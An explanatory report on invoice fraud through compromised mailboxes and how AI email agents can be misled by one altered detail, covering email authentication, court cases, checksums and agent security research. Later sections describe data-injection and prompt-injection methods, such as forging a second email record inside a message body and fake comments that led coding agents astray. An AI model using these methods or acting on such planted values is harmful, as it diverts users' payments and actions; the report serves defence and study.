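# AI agents in compromised inboxes: attacks that change one detail in authentic content

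## Payment fraud by email, and the agents that now read the mail

Business email compromise is fraud in which someone takes over or impersonates a business email account to redirect money or obtain information. In many cases the victim really does owe the money, so the fraudster only has to change where the payment goes. The fraudster can do this with a subtle edit, which changes one or a few consequential details in otherwise authentic content. Some companies now let AI models read their mail and act on it, so the reader of the altered message may be software that can make the payment itself.

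In an invented example, a furniture maker buys timber from a sawmill it has dealt with for six years. The two firms arrange a delivery by email, and the sawmill issues an invoice for 48,200 euros, payable to its bank account ending in 3086. The invoice reaches the furniture maker as a PDF in the same email thread, below weeks of real messages about plank lengths and drying times. The order number, amount, tax and due date are correct, but the PDF now lists a fraudster's account, ending in 7741.

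Plenty of invoice fraud is cruder than this. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, reported on a campaign of more than a million emails that Microsoft's researchers found in early August 2026. The senders posed as top executives and told accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. They included a fake invoice and a made-up forwarded thread between the executive and ServiceNow, a software company. A suspicious clerk could check whether the firm owed ServiceNow anything, but the same check would not expose the fraud against the furniture maker, which does owe the sawmill money.

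### Three routes to the inbox

The altered invoice could have come from a forged sender address, a lookalike domain, or a compromised mailbox, meaning a real account that an intruder can read and send from. The SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards let a receiving mail server check where a message came from. They work fairly well against forged addresses but do very little against lookalike domains or compromised mailboxes.

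SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the sending server against that list. However, SPF applies to a return address that the servers exchange when they hand over the message, which the reader normally doesn't see. The From line on the screen can show a different domain.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs a message with a private key. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from the signing domain's records and checks that the signed parts arrived unchanged. Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, describes this as a way for a domain's owner to "claim some responsibility" for a message, and treats the signer's identity as separate from the purported author's. A valid signature can therefore come from a domain unrelated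 to the one in the From line.

DMARC ties SPF and DKIM to the address that the reader sees. Under the current version, set out in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes if it passes SPF or DKIM and the domain that passed matches the domain in the From line. The match can be strict (the two domains are identical) or relaxed (both belong under the same organisation's domain). The domain's owner also publishes a preference for how receivers should treat messages that fail: take no action, quarantine or reject.

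Suppose the fraudster types the sawmill's address into the From line. The fraudster's server is not on the sawmill's SPF list and has no key to sign for the sawmill. It might pass SPF for some domain of its own, but that domain does not match the From line, so the message fails DMARC. If the sawmill has asked receivers to reject failures, and the furniture maker's mail provider honours the request, the forgery never arrives. But some domain owners publish a DMARC record only to collect reports, and receivers don't have to honour a request to reject failures. Herr and Levine note that some legitimate mail fails the check, which gives providers a reason not to reject every failure.

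A lookalike domain avoids all this. The fraudster registers a name one letter away from the sawmill's, publishes SPF and DMARC records for it, signs the mail with DKIM, and passes all three checks. The result is accurate, since the message did come from the domain in the From line. Herr and Levine state that DMARC does not address visually similar domains or abuse of the display name, the free-text sender name that many mail programs show in place of the address. According to Caught in Dot's *Dorchester Workers Union victim to over $6.4M in business email compromise scam*, a fraudster deceived a workers' union in Dorchester, Massachusetts, in January 2023 by sending a request to change payment details from an address one letter different from that of the union's investment consultant. The union lost $6.4 million, and the Department of Justice later secured the forfeiture of about $5.3 million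 in proceeds and related property.

An intruder inside the sawmill's email account can send messages from the sawmill's real domain. The sawmill's own provider sends and signs them, so they pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC like any other message from the sawmill. DKIM proves that nobody altered the signed content between the sending and receiving servers, but the intruder altered the invoice before the server signed it. *RFC 5863 DKIM DEVOPS*, a developer's notes on running DKIM published on kilabit.info, describes a signature as a claim about the content's integrity, not its validity.

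The intruder can also be in the furniture maker's mailbox. The sawmill's real email then arrives and passes every check, but the intruder replaces it with an altered copy before anyone reads it. The checks end at delivery, so they don't detect the swap. The copy may well come from a lookalike domain, since the intruder has no access to the sawmill's account.

In all of these cases, a DMARC pass is evidence about a domain. Herr and Levine write that it indicates only that the domain's owner authorised the use of that domain. They list content analysis, which would include checking the account number on the invoice, as out of scope.

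### How a mailbox takeover runs

The intruder often gets in with a password that the owner typed into a fake login page or reused on a service that later leaked it. The intruder then reads old threads to learn who pays whom, what the invoices look like, who approves them and how people end their emails, and waits for a payment worth taking. The wait can last days or weeks, and the mailbox works normally the whole time.

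When the payment comes up, the intruder changes the bank details, either in the invoice itself or in a follow-up message announcing a new account. After that, the intruder mostly works to hide the fraud, since the real supplier will eventually ask where the money is and the customer may reply with a question. Intruders commonly set up mailbox rules that move such messages to a folder nobody opens. If the altered message came from a lookalike address, the customer's replies go to the intruder, who can answer them. The longer both sides think the payment is on its way, the more time the intruder has to empty the account.

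According to the Department of Justice, the criminals who defrauded the city of New Haven controlled one real email address and created a fake one for the city's bus company. They prepared by sending test emails between the two, then used the fake address to change the bus company's payment details. New Haven then sent about $5.9 million to their account. The government recovered about $1.2 million through forfeiture, and banks returned roughly $3.6 million more.

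### The Hawarden case

Judith Hawarden, a South African pensioner, lost R5.5 million to a mailbox intruder in August 2019. The judgment of the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa in *Edward Nathan Sonnenberg Inc v Judith Mary Hawarden* (2024) records the fraud in unusual detail, hour by hour. She had bought a property for R6 million that May. The estate agent's email asking for the R500,000 deposit warned her about cybercrime and advised her to confirm the bank details by phone, which she did.

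Hawarden owed the rest to the seller's law firm, Edward Nathan Sonnenberg (ENS). On 20 August a secretary at ENS emailed her a letter with the firm's correct bank details. An intruder who had got into Hawarden's email account some days before intercepted it, and the next morning she received a version with a different account. She phoned the real secretary to discuss the letter, and asked whether she could transfer the money directly if her bank could not provide a guarantee in time. The secretary agreed, and at 16:18 emailed her the account details on the bank's letterhead, with a letter from the bank warning about fraud.

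That email never reached Hawarden. At 16:39 she received the intruder's version, which read as the follow-up to the phone call she had just had. She did not notice that the bank details were different, the fraud warning was gone, and the sender's domain contained "afirca" instead of "africa".

On 22 August she went to her bank and made the transfer with an employee's help. While there, she spoke on the phone to two people at ENS. One talked to her about interest rates, and she told the other that she had the emails with the bank details. She did not check the account number with either person.

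The intruder did much of the work after the payment. Hawarden emailed her proof of payment at 12:55, and five hours later ENS received an altered version showing a payment into ENS's own account. When the secretary wrote to thank her, the intruder held the message back and three days later passed it on without the line promising to tell her when the money arrived. The intruder also emailed ENS in Hawarden's name, claiming in one email that the transfer still needed authorisation and in another that it had come back and she would have to redo it. The two sides discovered the fraud on 29 August, a week after the payment, and the receiving bank could not retrieve the money.

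A lower court had ordered ENS to compensate her, but the appeal court reversed the order, partly because she had known to verify the estate agent's details in May and could not explain why she hadn't done the same in August. The judges also reasoned that a warning from ENS would have been meaningless, since the criminal was already in her email account. That seems right on the facts, because the intruder removed the warning that ENS did send.

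A second judgment, the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa's *Intengo Imoto (Pty) Ltd t/a Northcliff Nissan v Zoutpansberg Motor Wholesalers CC* (2025), is closer to the timber invoice, though the evidence is thinner. One car dealer sold another two vehicles for R145,000 each and emailed the invoices. The buyer paid both amounts into an account at the right bank but with the wrong number. The seller's IT witness was certain that someone had intercepted the email and changed an attachment, but he had no access to the buyer's server and could not establish when this happened. The court accepted, without forensic proof, that the evidence pointed to an interception on the buyer's side. A salesman at the seller had also received proofs of payment showing the wrong account number but still released both vehicles.

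The judges in that case held that a buyer who pays the wrong account still owes the seller, and remarked that such incidents seem to happen often. Courts elsewhere have made the seller bear the loss. Heuking's *Compensation for insecure invoice delivery* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a German appeal ruling on a 15,000-euro invoice that someone altered after a tradesman's business emailed it to a private customer. The court held that the business could not demand payment a second time because it had sent the invoice without sufficient security.

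### Reported losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime, mainly from the United States. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported losing $3.05 billion to business email compromise in 2025. Only investment fraud cost more, at $8.65 billion.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | about $137,000 |
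| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | about $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |

The 2025 total was a tenth higher than the 2024 total because there were more complaints. The average loss per complaint has fallen two years in a row, but it is still about six times the average across all crimes reported to IC3. Business email compromise made up roughly 2.5% of complaints and almost 15% of losses.

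These figures do not measure losses from altered invoices in real threads. The FBI's category also includes frauds that use hijacked phone numbers and virtual meetings, and the annual totals do not separate mailbox takeovers from lookalike addresses. The totals count only losses that victims report, so the true losses are probably higher.

Most of the money leaves by wire transfer, as CyberScoop noted from the same data, and a quick report can sometimes stop a transfer. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 incidents of fraud of all kinds, and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. Chance also played a part in April 2025, when a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million in response to a fraudulent request. Its bank recalled the wire because the receiving account had come up a month earlier in the case of a home buyer in Missouri, and the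 receiving bank had frozen the account.

### Email agents

In all of these cases, a person read the message and arranged the payment. An email agent can do both. It combines a language model, of the kind behind chatbots, with software that gives the model the user's mail and documents and carries out the actions it selects, such as replying, editing records or paying.

The agent's user or employer decides what it can read. Typically it can search the inbox and sent mail, follow whole threads and open attachments, and often it can see the calendar, contacts and shared files. In an accounts department it may also have access to the supplier list and the ledger. Permission to act varies more. Some agents only draft replies for a person to send, while others send mail themselves, file or delete messages and update supplier records. An agent with access to a payment system might prepare transfers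 for someone to approve, or make them without approval up to a set limit.

The agent does these things through tool calls, which are requests by the model to run a function. The developer gives the model a list of functions and the inputs each one takes. To use one, the model writes its name and inputs in a fixed format. The surrounding software then runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text to read.

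In the timber invoice example, the clerk at the furniture maker might tell the agent to pay the invoices due this week. The model calls one function to find the sawmill's email thread and another to get the text of the PDF. It then calls `send_money` with the amount, 48,200 euros, and the account number from the invoice, which ends in 7741. The call is in the right format and the clerk has the authority to pay, so the software makes the transfer.

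Prompt injection means placing text in content an agent reads so that the agent acts against its user's intent. It is possible because the model receives the user's request and incoming mail as one body of text, and can mistake an outsider's words for an instruction it should follow.

The altered invoice contains a wrong number but no instruction. This is called data injection, an attack in which the agent keeps to the user's task but uses a value the attacker supplied. An intruder with access to the mailbox could plant an instruction or change a value, or could use the owner's AI assistant if the account has one. Hawarden spoke to the law firm by phone and could have asked someone to read out the account number. An agent that works only inside the mailbox cannot do this unless its developers build in a call-back or a bank check, and the intruder could already have altered any older email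 it consults to confirm the number.

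## Why one changed detail is hard to detect

A careful clerk could examine the altered timber invoice at length and find nothing wrong. The account ending in 7741 exists, the layout is the sawmill's own, and the sawmill is waiting for 48,200 euros. Whether anyone catches the change depends on what the attacker can write and what the reader can compare it with.

### The threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, capabilities and limits. For this fraud, we can model a document as a set of fields, each with a name *f* and a value *v*. The timber invoice has fields for the supplier, order number, amount, tax, due date and bank account. We write the real document as *D* = {(*f*₁, *v*₁), …, (*f*ₙ, *v*ₙ)}. The attacker replaces the value of one field and leaves the rest unchanged.

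The attacker has to change a field that determines where money or authority goes, such as a bank account number, the address to which an agent sends a signed contract, or the name of the person who gets access to a shared folder. Sometimes the attacker must also change a second field, such as the bank name beside the account number, to keep the first one plausible.

The attacker succeeds if the agent acts on the false value and nobody notices until it is too late to recover the money. We assume that the attacker has read the earlier correspondence, writes as well as the real sender, and controls a working bank account. We also assume that the attacker cannot change the agent's model or software, the user's request, or any record in a system they have not broken into.

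Now suppose the agent has only the invoice, which lists an account ending in 7741. That may be the sawmill's real account, or the real account may end in 3086 and an intruder has changed the number on the invoice. The agent receives exactly the same document in both cases, so it has no basis for answering differently, and any fixed answer is wrong in one of them. A more capable model has the same problem, because the document doesn't contain the fact that separates the two cases.

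Some fields are easier to protect. If the attacker raises the total on the timber invoice, anyone who adds the price of the planks and the tax can see that it is wrong. An account number can't be checked this way because it can't be worked out from anything else on the page.

### Origin, integrity and truth

Someone who calls an email "genuine" might mean that it came from the account it names, that nobody altered it on the way, or that its contents are true. These are separate properties, but people easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the others.

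The email standards cover only part of the first two. A DMARC pass authenticates the sawmill's domain but not the person or mailbox that sent the message, because Herr and Levine limit DMARC's scope to authenticating domains.

DKIM vouches for integrity between the two mail servers, but Kucherawy notes that the signature may cover only some of the message.

No email standard checks whether a message's content is true, and newer signing schemes don't either. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), from the web standards consortium W3C, describes a format for digitally signed claims. It warns that being able to verify a credential does not imply that its claims are true.

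Even without an attacker, a message can have one of these properties and lack another. A clerk at the sawmill might mistype the account number in an email that has the right origin and arrives intact, or send the correct number from a private address, which makes the origin look wrong. Whether the payment reaches the sawmill depends only on whether the account number is correct. Origin and integrity are evidence that it is, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the attacker is.

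### Four attacker positions

The table lists four positions, from weakest to strongest. "Still hold" means the attacker cannot defeat the check from that position alone.

| Attacker | What the attacker can write | Checks that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can send mail | New messages from a forged address, a lookalike domain or an unrelated account | DMARC against forged addresses, if the receiver enforces it; comparing the sender with known contacts; searching old mail; the supplier list; a call to a known number |
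| Forger of a thread | The same, plus invented or copied "earlier" messages below the new one | The same, plus looking for the quoted messages in the mailboxes of the people who supposedly sent them |
| Holder of the supplier's mailbox | Real messages from the supplier's real account, including replies in real threads | The customer's own copies of older invoices; the supplier list; a call to a known number |
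| Holder of the agent user's own mailbox | Anything in the mailbox, old or new, plus mail in the user's name | Only records and channels outside the mailbox, such as a separate accounting system, past bank statements or a call to a number stored elsewhere |

A forged thread works because quoted messages are ordinary text in the body of an email, and anyone can type them. Eaton, who works on detection at the email-security company Sublime, analyzed one such attack that impersonated ServiceNow. The attacker had made up a four-message thread in which a ServiceNow executive announced an invoice and an employee of the target company approved it. The person asked to pay had supposedly joined the conversation late, so not finding the earlier messages in that person's mailbox would have proved little. The mailbox to check was that of the employee who had supposedly approved the invoice.

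If someone emails the sawmill to ask about the new account, an intruder in the sawmill's mailbox can reply from the right address. But the intruder cannot reach the furniture maker's copies of the sawmill's older invoices, which show the account ending in 3086. An agent with access to those copies could find the discrepancy in seconds.

An intruder in the furniture maker's mailbox can change the older invoices as well. In principle, the agent could recheck the DKIM signatures on stored mail, and an edited message would fail. But Kucherawy lists archiving among the things DKIM was not designed for, and once a domain's owner withdraws a key, nobody can use it to check old signatures.

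The same break-in can put an attacker in a different position relative to different agents. *An application of cyberpsychology in business email compromise* (2020) describes a 2018 fraud against the company Unatrac. Intruders got the chief financial officer's password with a fake login page, then used the officer's mailbox to send the finance department fake invoices built on real templates. They also marked incoming mail as read and moved it out of sight. The department made 15 payments, totalling $11 million. An agent working for the finance chief would have had the intruder inside its own user's mailbox. An agent working for the finance department would have seen the intruder as a trusted sender, much as if a supplier's mailbox had been taken over, and could still have relied on the department's own records.

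### What a checksum catches

Many payment systems check an account number before they send money, and a clerk or an agent might be reassured when the number passes. The International Bank Account Number (IBAN), which 89 countries used by the end of 2024, consists of a country code, two check digits that make such a check possible, and the domestic account details. ISO's *Financial services — International bank account number (IBAN)* (2020) covers how to generate and test the check digits.

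Take the fictitious British number GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32. The test has four steps:

1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives WEST12345698765432GB82.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. W becomes 32, E becomes 14, and so on.
3. Read the result as one long number: 3214282912345698765432161182.
4. Divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The number passes if the remainder is 1, as it is here.

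Small changes to the number give these results:

| Number | What changed | Remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 | Nothing | 1 | Pass |
| GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 33 | Last digit mistyped | 28 | Fail |
| GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 23 | Last two digits swapped | 49 | Fail |
| GB55 WEST 1234 5698 7654 33 | A different account with its own check digits | 1 | Pass |

The test catches any single mistyped digit. Changing one digit adds or subtracts a number from 1 to 9 multiplied by a power of ten. Since 97 is prime and divides neither factor, the remainder has to change. In the second row, six digits follow the mistyped one, so the change adds 1,000,000. Dividing 1,000,000 by 97 leaves a remainder of 27, so the remainder for the whole number goes from 1 to 28.

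In the last row, a fraudster replaces the sawmill's account number instead of mistyping it. A bank has already issued correct check digits for the new number. The checksum does not show who owns an account or whether the account exists. For example, the *IBAN Validation API V4 Documentation*, a vendor's manual, gives an invented American IBAN that passes the test, although the United States does not use IBANs.

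### What reviewers notice

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, tested three reviewers with experience of loan processing or underwriting. The researchers started with 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar files. AI coding agents turned these into 134 forged PDFs by replacing the holder's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious loan applicants, leaving the layout, amounts and dates unchanged. Each reviewer received one applicant's files and did not know that they had been altered.

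The reviewers returned 132 judgements, and only 14 (10.6%) contained a concern that traced back to an actual edit. All 14 involved numbers that disagreed, such as an account number that differed between two parts of one statement. Editing had introduced these mismatches, and the researchers knowingly left them in.

| Mismatch in the file | Judgements | Concerns that traced to an edit |
|---|---|---|
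| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only with other files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Reviewers' concerns about appearance did not help them find the changes. They thought some savings statements had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same shading. They also questioned a large transfer, an empty account and some oddly small amounts, all of which were real.

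The study is small, and because all its files were forged, it cannot show how often reviewers would suspect genuine documents. Most of the files without a mismatch were credit-card statements, so the type of document may explain part of the difference. The researchers also work for a company that sells document-fraud detection. Even so, the pattern fits the timber invoice. Its account number appears once and nothing else on the page contradicts it, so the useful check is to compare it with older invoices. These reviewers were bad at comparing across files, but software can do it exactly.

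A changed detail is hard to see partly because it takes up so little of the page. *VeriOrigin* (2026) tested 100 pairs of genuine and forged pages, in which the forged field covered a median of 0.8% of the page. VeriOrigin hides a watermark in a page before anyone can tamper with it, then looks for where the watermark is damaged. It located the forged areas with an F1 score of 0.955, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Two other methods scored 0.812 and 0.131.

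The watermark helps because it was there before the forgery. It might expose an intruder who edits the sawmill's PDF in the furniture maker's mailbox, but it would help less against one who can use the sawmill's own software to produce a new, watermarked invoice.

### Base rates

Fraud is rare among invoices, so most of the invoices that even a good detector flags are honest. Suppose a company receives 20,000 invoices a year. In 204 of them, the bank account differs from the one on file for that supplier. Four of those are frauds, and the other 200 are honest changes, because suppliers do switch banks. The company's detector flags 90% of frauds and 5% of honest invoices. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with others.

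| | Screen every invoice | Screen only changed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices screened | 20,000 | 204 |
| Frauds flagged | 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 | 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 |
| Honest invoices flagged | 19,996 × 0.05 ≈ 1,000 | 200 × 0.05 = 10 |
| Precision (share of flags that are frauds) | 3.6 ÷ 1,003.4 ≈ 0.4% | 3.6 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 26% |

The detector catches the same frauds in both columns, and only the number of false alarms differs. The company removed most of the false alarms by comparing each account number with its records before running the detector. That comparison multiplies the odds of fraud among the invoices the detector checks by 100, from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 50. A flag from the detector multiplies the odds by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05). To reach 26% precision on all 20,000 invoices, the detector would have to flag only about 0.05% of honest ones.

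The example assumes that the detector is equally reliable on both sets of invoices. This is optimistic, because an honest notice of new bank details reads a lot like a fraudulent one. If the detector flagged 20% of honest changes instead of 5%, precision would fall to about 8%, which is still more than twenty times the precision of screening every invoice.

Low precision can be acceptable when each missed fraud is expensive. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) argues that detectors should prioritize recall, the share of frauds they catch, because this type of fraud causes such large losses. If each fraud costs 48,200 euros and each alert takes 15 minutes to investigate, screening every invoice means about 250 hours of work to stop losses of some 174,000 euros. That would be a good trade, but it depends on staff investigating the thousandth alert as carefully as the first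 when only one alert in 279 is real.

The company could also drop the detector and verify all 204 changes by hand. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take 51 hours a year and give the company a chance to catch all four frauds.

### Trusted references

The supplier's account on file is a trusted reference, meaning a record that the attacker cannot alter and that the agent or a person can check a value against. In the two cases that the agent could not tell apart, the invoices are identical, but the supplier list shows 3086 in one and 7741 in the other. Detection therefore depends more on having such a record than on how suspicious the text looks.

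In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed rules for keeping business data correct. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) summarizes them. Trusted data must match the real world, and somebody must verify that they do. Programs must validate untrusted input or reject it. Under these rules, the account number on an incoming invoice is untrusted input, even if the company knows the supplier well.

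*A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) uses the term "context" for information outside an email that helps classify it. An old thread is useful context for detecting an outsider's email, but not if the attacker can rewrite the thread. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends checking a document's issuer and underlying record through an authenticated channel rather than relying on its logos, seals or reference numbers.

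A record can also become unreliable as a reference. If an agent may update the supplier list because of an email, an attacker who can send a convincing email can change the list, and an altered invoice will then match it. The attacker can also change the list if it is a spreadsheet that opens with the mailbox password. Clark and Wilson's rules call for separation of duties, and the workshop's example was purchasing, where different people order the goods, receive them and authorise payment. A working group at the workshop also observed that data become more doubtful the longer they go without being verified again.

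A reference doesn't settle every case, either. A new supplier has no account on file. When a known supplier's account has changed, the mismatch shows only that something needs checking. In the example above, 200 of the 204 changes were legitimate.

### Traces in style, timing and metadata

Many real frauds fall short of the ideal forgery in the threat model, and the message itself can then reveal the fraud. The ServiceNow attack that Eaton examined came from an address unrelated to the employee whose name it displayed, and replies would have gone to another domain. The email's hidden code contained comments labelling each message in the fake thread, apparently left over from a prompt to an AI model. The revision history of an attached tax form showed that the attacker had first filled it in for a different company. Eaton found the same base file in several other attacks.

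Timing can also help with detection. A change of bank details a few days before an unusually large payment deserves more attention than one in a quiet month. Style can help as well, for example if a supplier who has always written two-line emails suddenly sends four polite paragraphs.

Software can find some of these traces more easily than people can. In the loan study, some forged pay stubs still had the original holder's name in their bookmarks. No reviewer mentioned it, though Ren and colleagues did not know whether the reviewers' PDF programs displayed bookmarks. An agent that receives only the extracted text of a PDF would also miss the bookmarks.

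Traces of fraud are most useful against outsiders and people who forge threads, because they have to imitate the sender. An intruder in the supplier's mailbox can reply in the real thread from the real address, and can copy the supplier's style from years of sent mail. A trace is good evidence of fraud, but a message without one from that mailbox is weak evidence that the account number is right.

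## How a false value passes through an agent into an action

Suppose the altered timber invoice contains no such traces, and the clerk tells the agent to pay the invoices due this week. The agent carries out such a request one tool call at a time. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes this process as a loop in which the result of each call enters the model's context (all the text the model has to work from) before the model chooses its next step.

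The account number ending in 7741 goes through this loop several times before the agent uses it to make a payment. By then, the agent has lost most of the information about where the number came from.

### From the mailbox to the payment

The agent first calls a function that searches the mailbox. The stored email contains a good deal of evidence about its origin, such as the results of the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks and the address that replies would go to. The function may pass on very little of this. In an example from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, an email reaches the model as four fields. The timber invoice might look like this, with the text of the PDF added to the body:

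```
{"email_id": "4127",
 "sender": "accounts@sawmill.example",
 "subject": "Invoice for spruce planks",
 "body": "... Total 48,200 euros. Account ending 7741 ..."}
```

A model that receives only these fields cannot check whether the message passed DMARC. The mail service supplies the sender field and whoever wrote the email controls the body, but only field names and punctuation separate the two in the model's context.

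Next, the model picks out the supplier, the amount and the account number by writing them as new text, so the account number in its output is a copy with no link back to the PDF. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a value back through the code. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, point out that this doesn't work for a language model, because every part of the input can influence the output. Measuring that influence usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

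Developers can label each value with its origin, but the label can get lost at this step too. Choi and colleagues found an example in CaMeL, a defence that tracks where data came from. When one of its models extracted a value from a tool's result, the software didn't copy the label, and the untrusted value got past the security policy. They reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

The agent may also find last year's invoice, which lists the account ending in 3086, and must then choose between two account numbers for the same supplier. Choosing the newer one is sensible because the old account may be closed, but it also favors the attacker, whose false number is the newer one. Wang and colleagues test a similar conflict, in which a user tells the agent to transfer money only if the account balance is above $5,000. The balance field shows $100, but the attacker has written a false claim into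 a description field. The model receives both fields as text, even though the bank's software produced the balance and a stranger wrote the description. Once the agent has settled on a value, it may pass on only that value, without mentioning the conflicting one.

The agent now fills in the tool call:

```
send_money(recipient="...7741", amount=48200)
```

The function has no input for the source of the account number, so the payment software can't distinguish a number the clerk typed from one the model copied out of an email. Wang and colleagues describe such copying as the agent unknowingly promoting untrusted data into a trusted parameter.

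The clerk's request allows the agent to do this. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort requests by how much the user spells out:

| Type of request | What the user specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | The action and its details | "Send 48,200 euros to the account ending in 3086" |
| Param-open | The action only; the agent reads the details from content | "Pay the sawmill's invoice" |
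| Action-open | Neither; the agent does what the content asks | "Deal with the sawmill's email" |

They note that people typically use agents for the two less specific types, since the point of delegating is to avoid spelling everything out. Paying an invoice is param-open because an invoice is partly meant to show the customer where to send the money.

Finally, the agent reports that it has paid the sawmill 48,200 euros. The report omits the account number, but the clerk knows the sawmill by name and probably won't notice. Asking for approval before the payment helps only if the request shows something the clerk can check. Choi and colleagues deceived a coding agent with a comment that appeared to come from a software project's maintainer. The agent then asked its user to approve installing a package "as suggested by maintainer". It had based that explanation on the false comment, so the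 approval request made the attack look more legitimate.

The payment also enters the furniture maker's bank history. Next month, an agent that compares the sawmill's new invoice with past payments will find the account ending in 7741 there, with nothing in the payment entry to show that the number came from an altered PDF.

### Instruction injection and data injection

An attacker can cause the same wrong payment with a command. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a security framework for agents, describes an assistant that extracts details from invoices so that a company can schedule payments. An attacker hides text in a legitimate-looking invoice, causing the assistant to replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. This is instruction injection, in which the agent treats outside text as a command.

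The timber invoice is a case of data injection, which Kim and colleagues define as supplying malicious data that does not explicitly instruct the agent to perform a task. The attacker relies on the agent trying to be helpful. Kim and colleagues compare data injection, and attacks that do instruct the agent, with older attacks on ordinary software. In code injection, an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's code. Computers guard against this by marking some areas of memory as data that the processor must not execute. That protection doesn't stop a data-only attack, which leaves the program's code alone and changes the values it works with.

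The definition covers two situations. In the first, the attacker's data ends up in a tool call or in the answer to the user. For example, a user asks the agent to email someone a news summary, and one of the articles contains a phishing link. In the second, the data determines what the agent does next. For example, a user asks the agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds a fake one. This is close to instruction injection, except that the user asked the agent to follow the text.

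The timber invoice is an example of the first situation. According to *SPA* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that work across many requests, the agent's plan can stay as the user intended during such an attack. A defence that checks only the sequence of steps would miss the attack.

Wang and colleagues call a closely related attack "parameter manipulation". The attacker alters a value, such as an account number or a filename, that the agent extracts from one tool's result and uses in the next tool call. In their example, a user asks the agent to find the cost of a team dinner in the bank records and send half of it to a colleague. The attacker has added a false "Correction" entry with a different total. The agent chooses the right function and the right colleague but sends the wrong amount. This example is near the border between the two types of injection because the entry supplies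 a false value and its "Correction" label also suggests which value to use.

The researchers tested eight defences against parameter manipulation and four other types of attack. Two of the defences, Progent and Melon, almost eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised function, but neither was significantly better than no defence against parameter manipulation. The researchers' explanation is that these defences check whether an action is allowed, and in these cases it was. The test included only 40 cases of parameter manipulation and used only GPT-4o-mini, which is now well out of date. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to current agents, but the explanation would apply to a better model too.

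### Data that passes for metadata

Some agents have rules about whom to trust. The clerk might tell the agent to accept new bank details only from the sawmill's own address, so the agent's decision depends on the sender field. Choi and colleagues studied agent data injection, their term for attacks on fields like this. It is a special case of data injection in which the model mistakes an outsider's text for information that the software supplied.

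They divide the model's input into three parts. The instructions, *I*, come from the developer and the user. The trusted data, *T*, come from the agent or its tools and include the sender field and the names of the functions the agent has called. The untrusted data, *U*, are whatever an outsider can write, such as an email's subject and body. The attacker places text, *A*, inside the untrusted data, which we write as *U* ‖ *A*.

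Instruction injection succeeds when the model produces almost the same output as it would if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* ‖ *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *A*, (*T*, *U*))

Agent data injection succeeds when the output is almost the same as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* ‖ *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* ‖ *A*, *U*))

The left side, which the model receives, has the same form in both cases. After a successful instruction injection, the agent abandons the user's task for the attacker's, whereas after agent data injection it continues the user's task using false information.

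In the email example, the attacker sends a message from their own address. Part of the body imitates the layout of a second email record, with Alice's address in the sender field. The mailbox contains one new email, but the model reads two, and the second seems to come from Alice. An agent told to act only on Alice's emails would follow that instruction and still do what the attacker wanted.

A conventional program would not make this mistake, because it separates records by exact punctuation and the mail tool marks any punctuation inside the body as ordinary text. A language model has no such strict rule, so it can treat marks as the boundary between two records even when a conventional program would reject them.

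The researchers confirmed the attack on ChatGPT and Claude with email access. When the user asked who had sent the message, each assistant named the forged sender. An attacker must know how the service formats emails for the model, and the researchers had to trick the models into revealing that format.

The researchers also deceived three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) with forged comments and a forged record of a code check that never took place. Three web-browsing agents clicked a "Buy Now" button because a fake entry in a product review carried the same identifier as the button. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, resisted because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the problems the researchers reported.

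### Results for six models

Choi and colleagues first tested models without an agent. They wrote 157 test cases, of which 112 used JSON, the text format of the email shown earlier, and 45 used descriptions of web pages. Each case included a simple question, such as who sent an email or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data.

| Model | Correct without an attack (JSON) | Attack success (JSON) | Attack success (web pages) |
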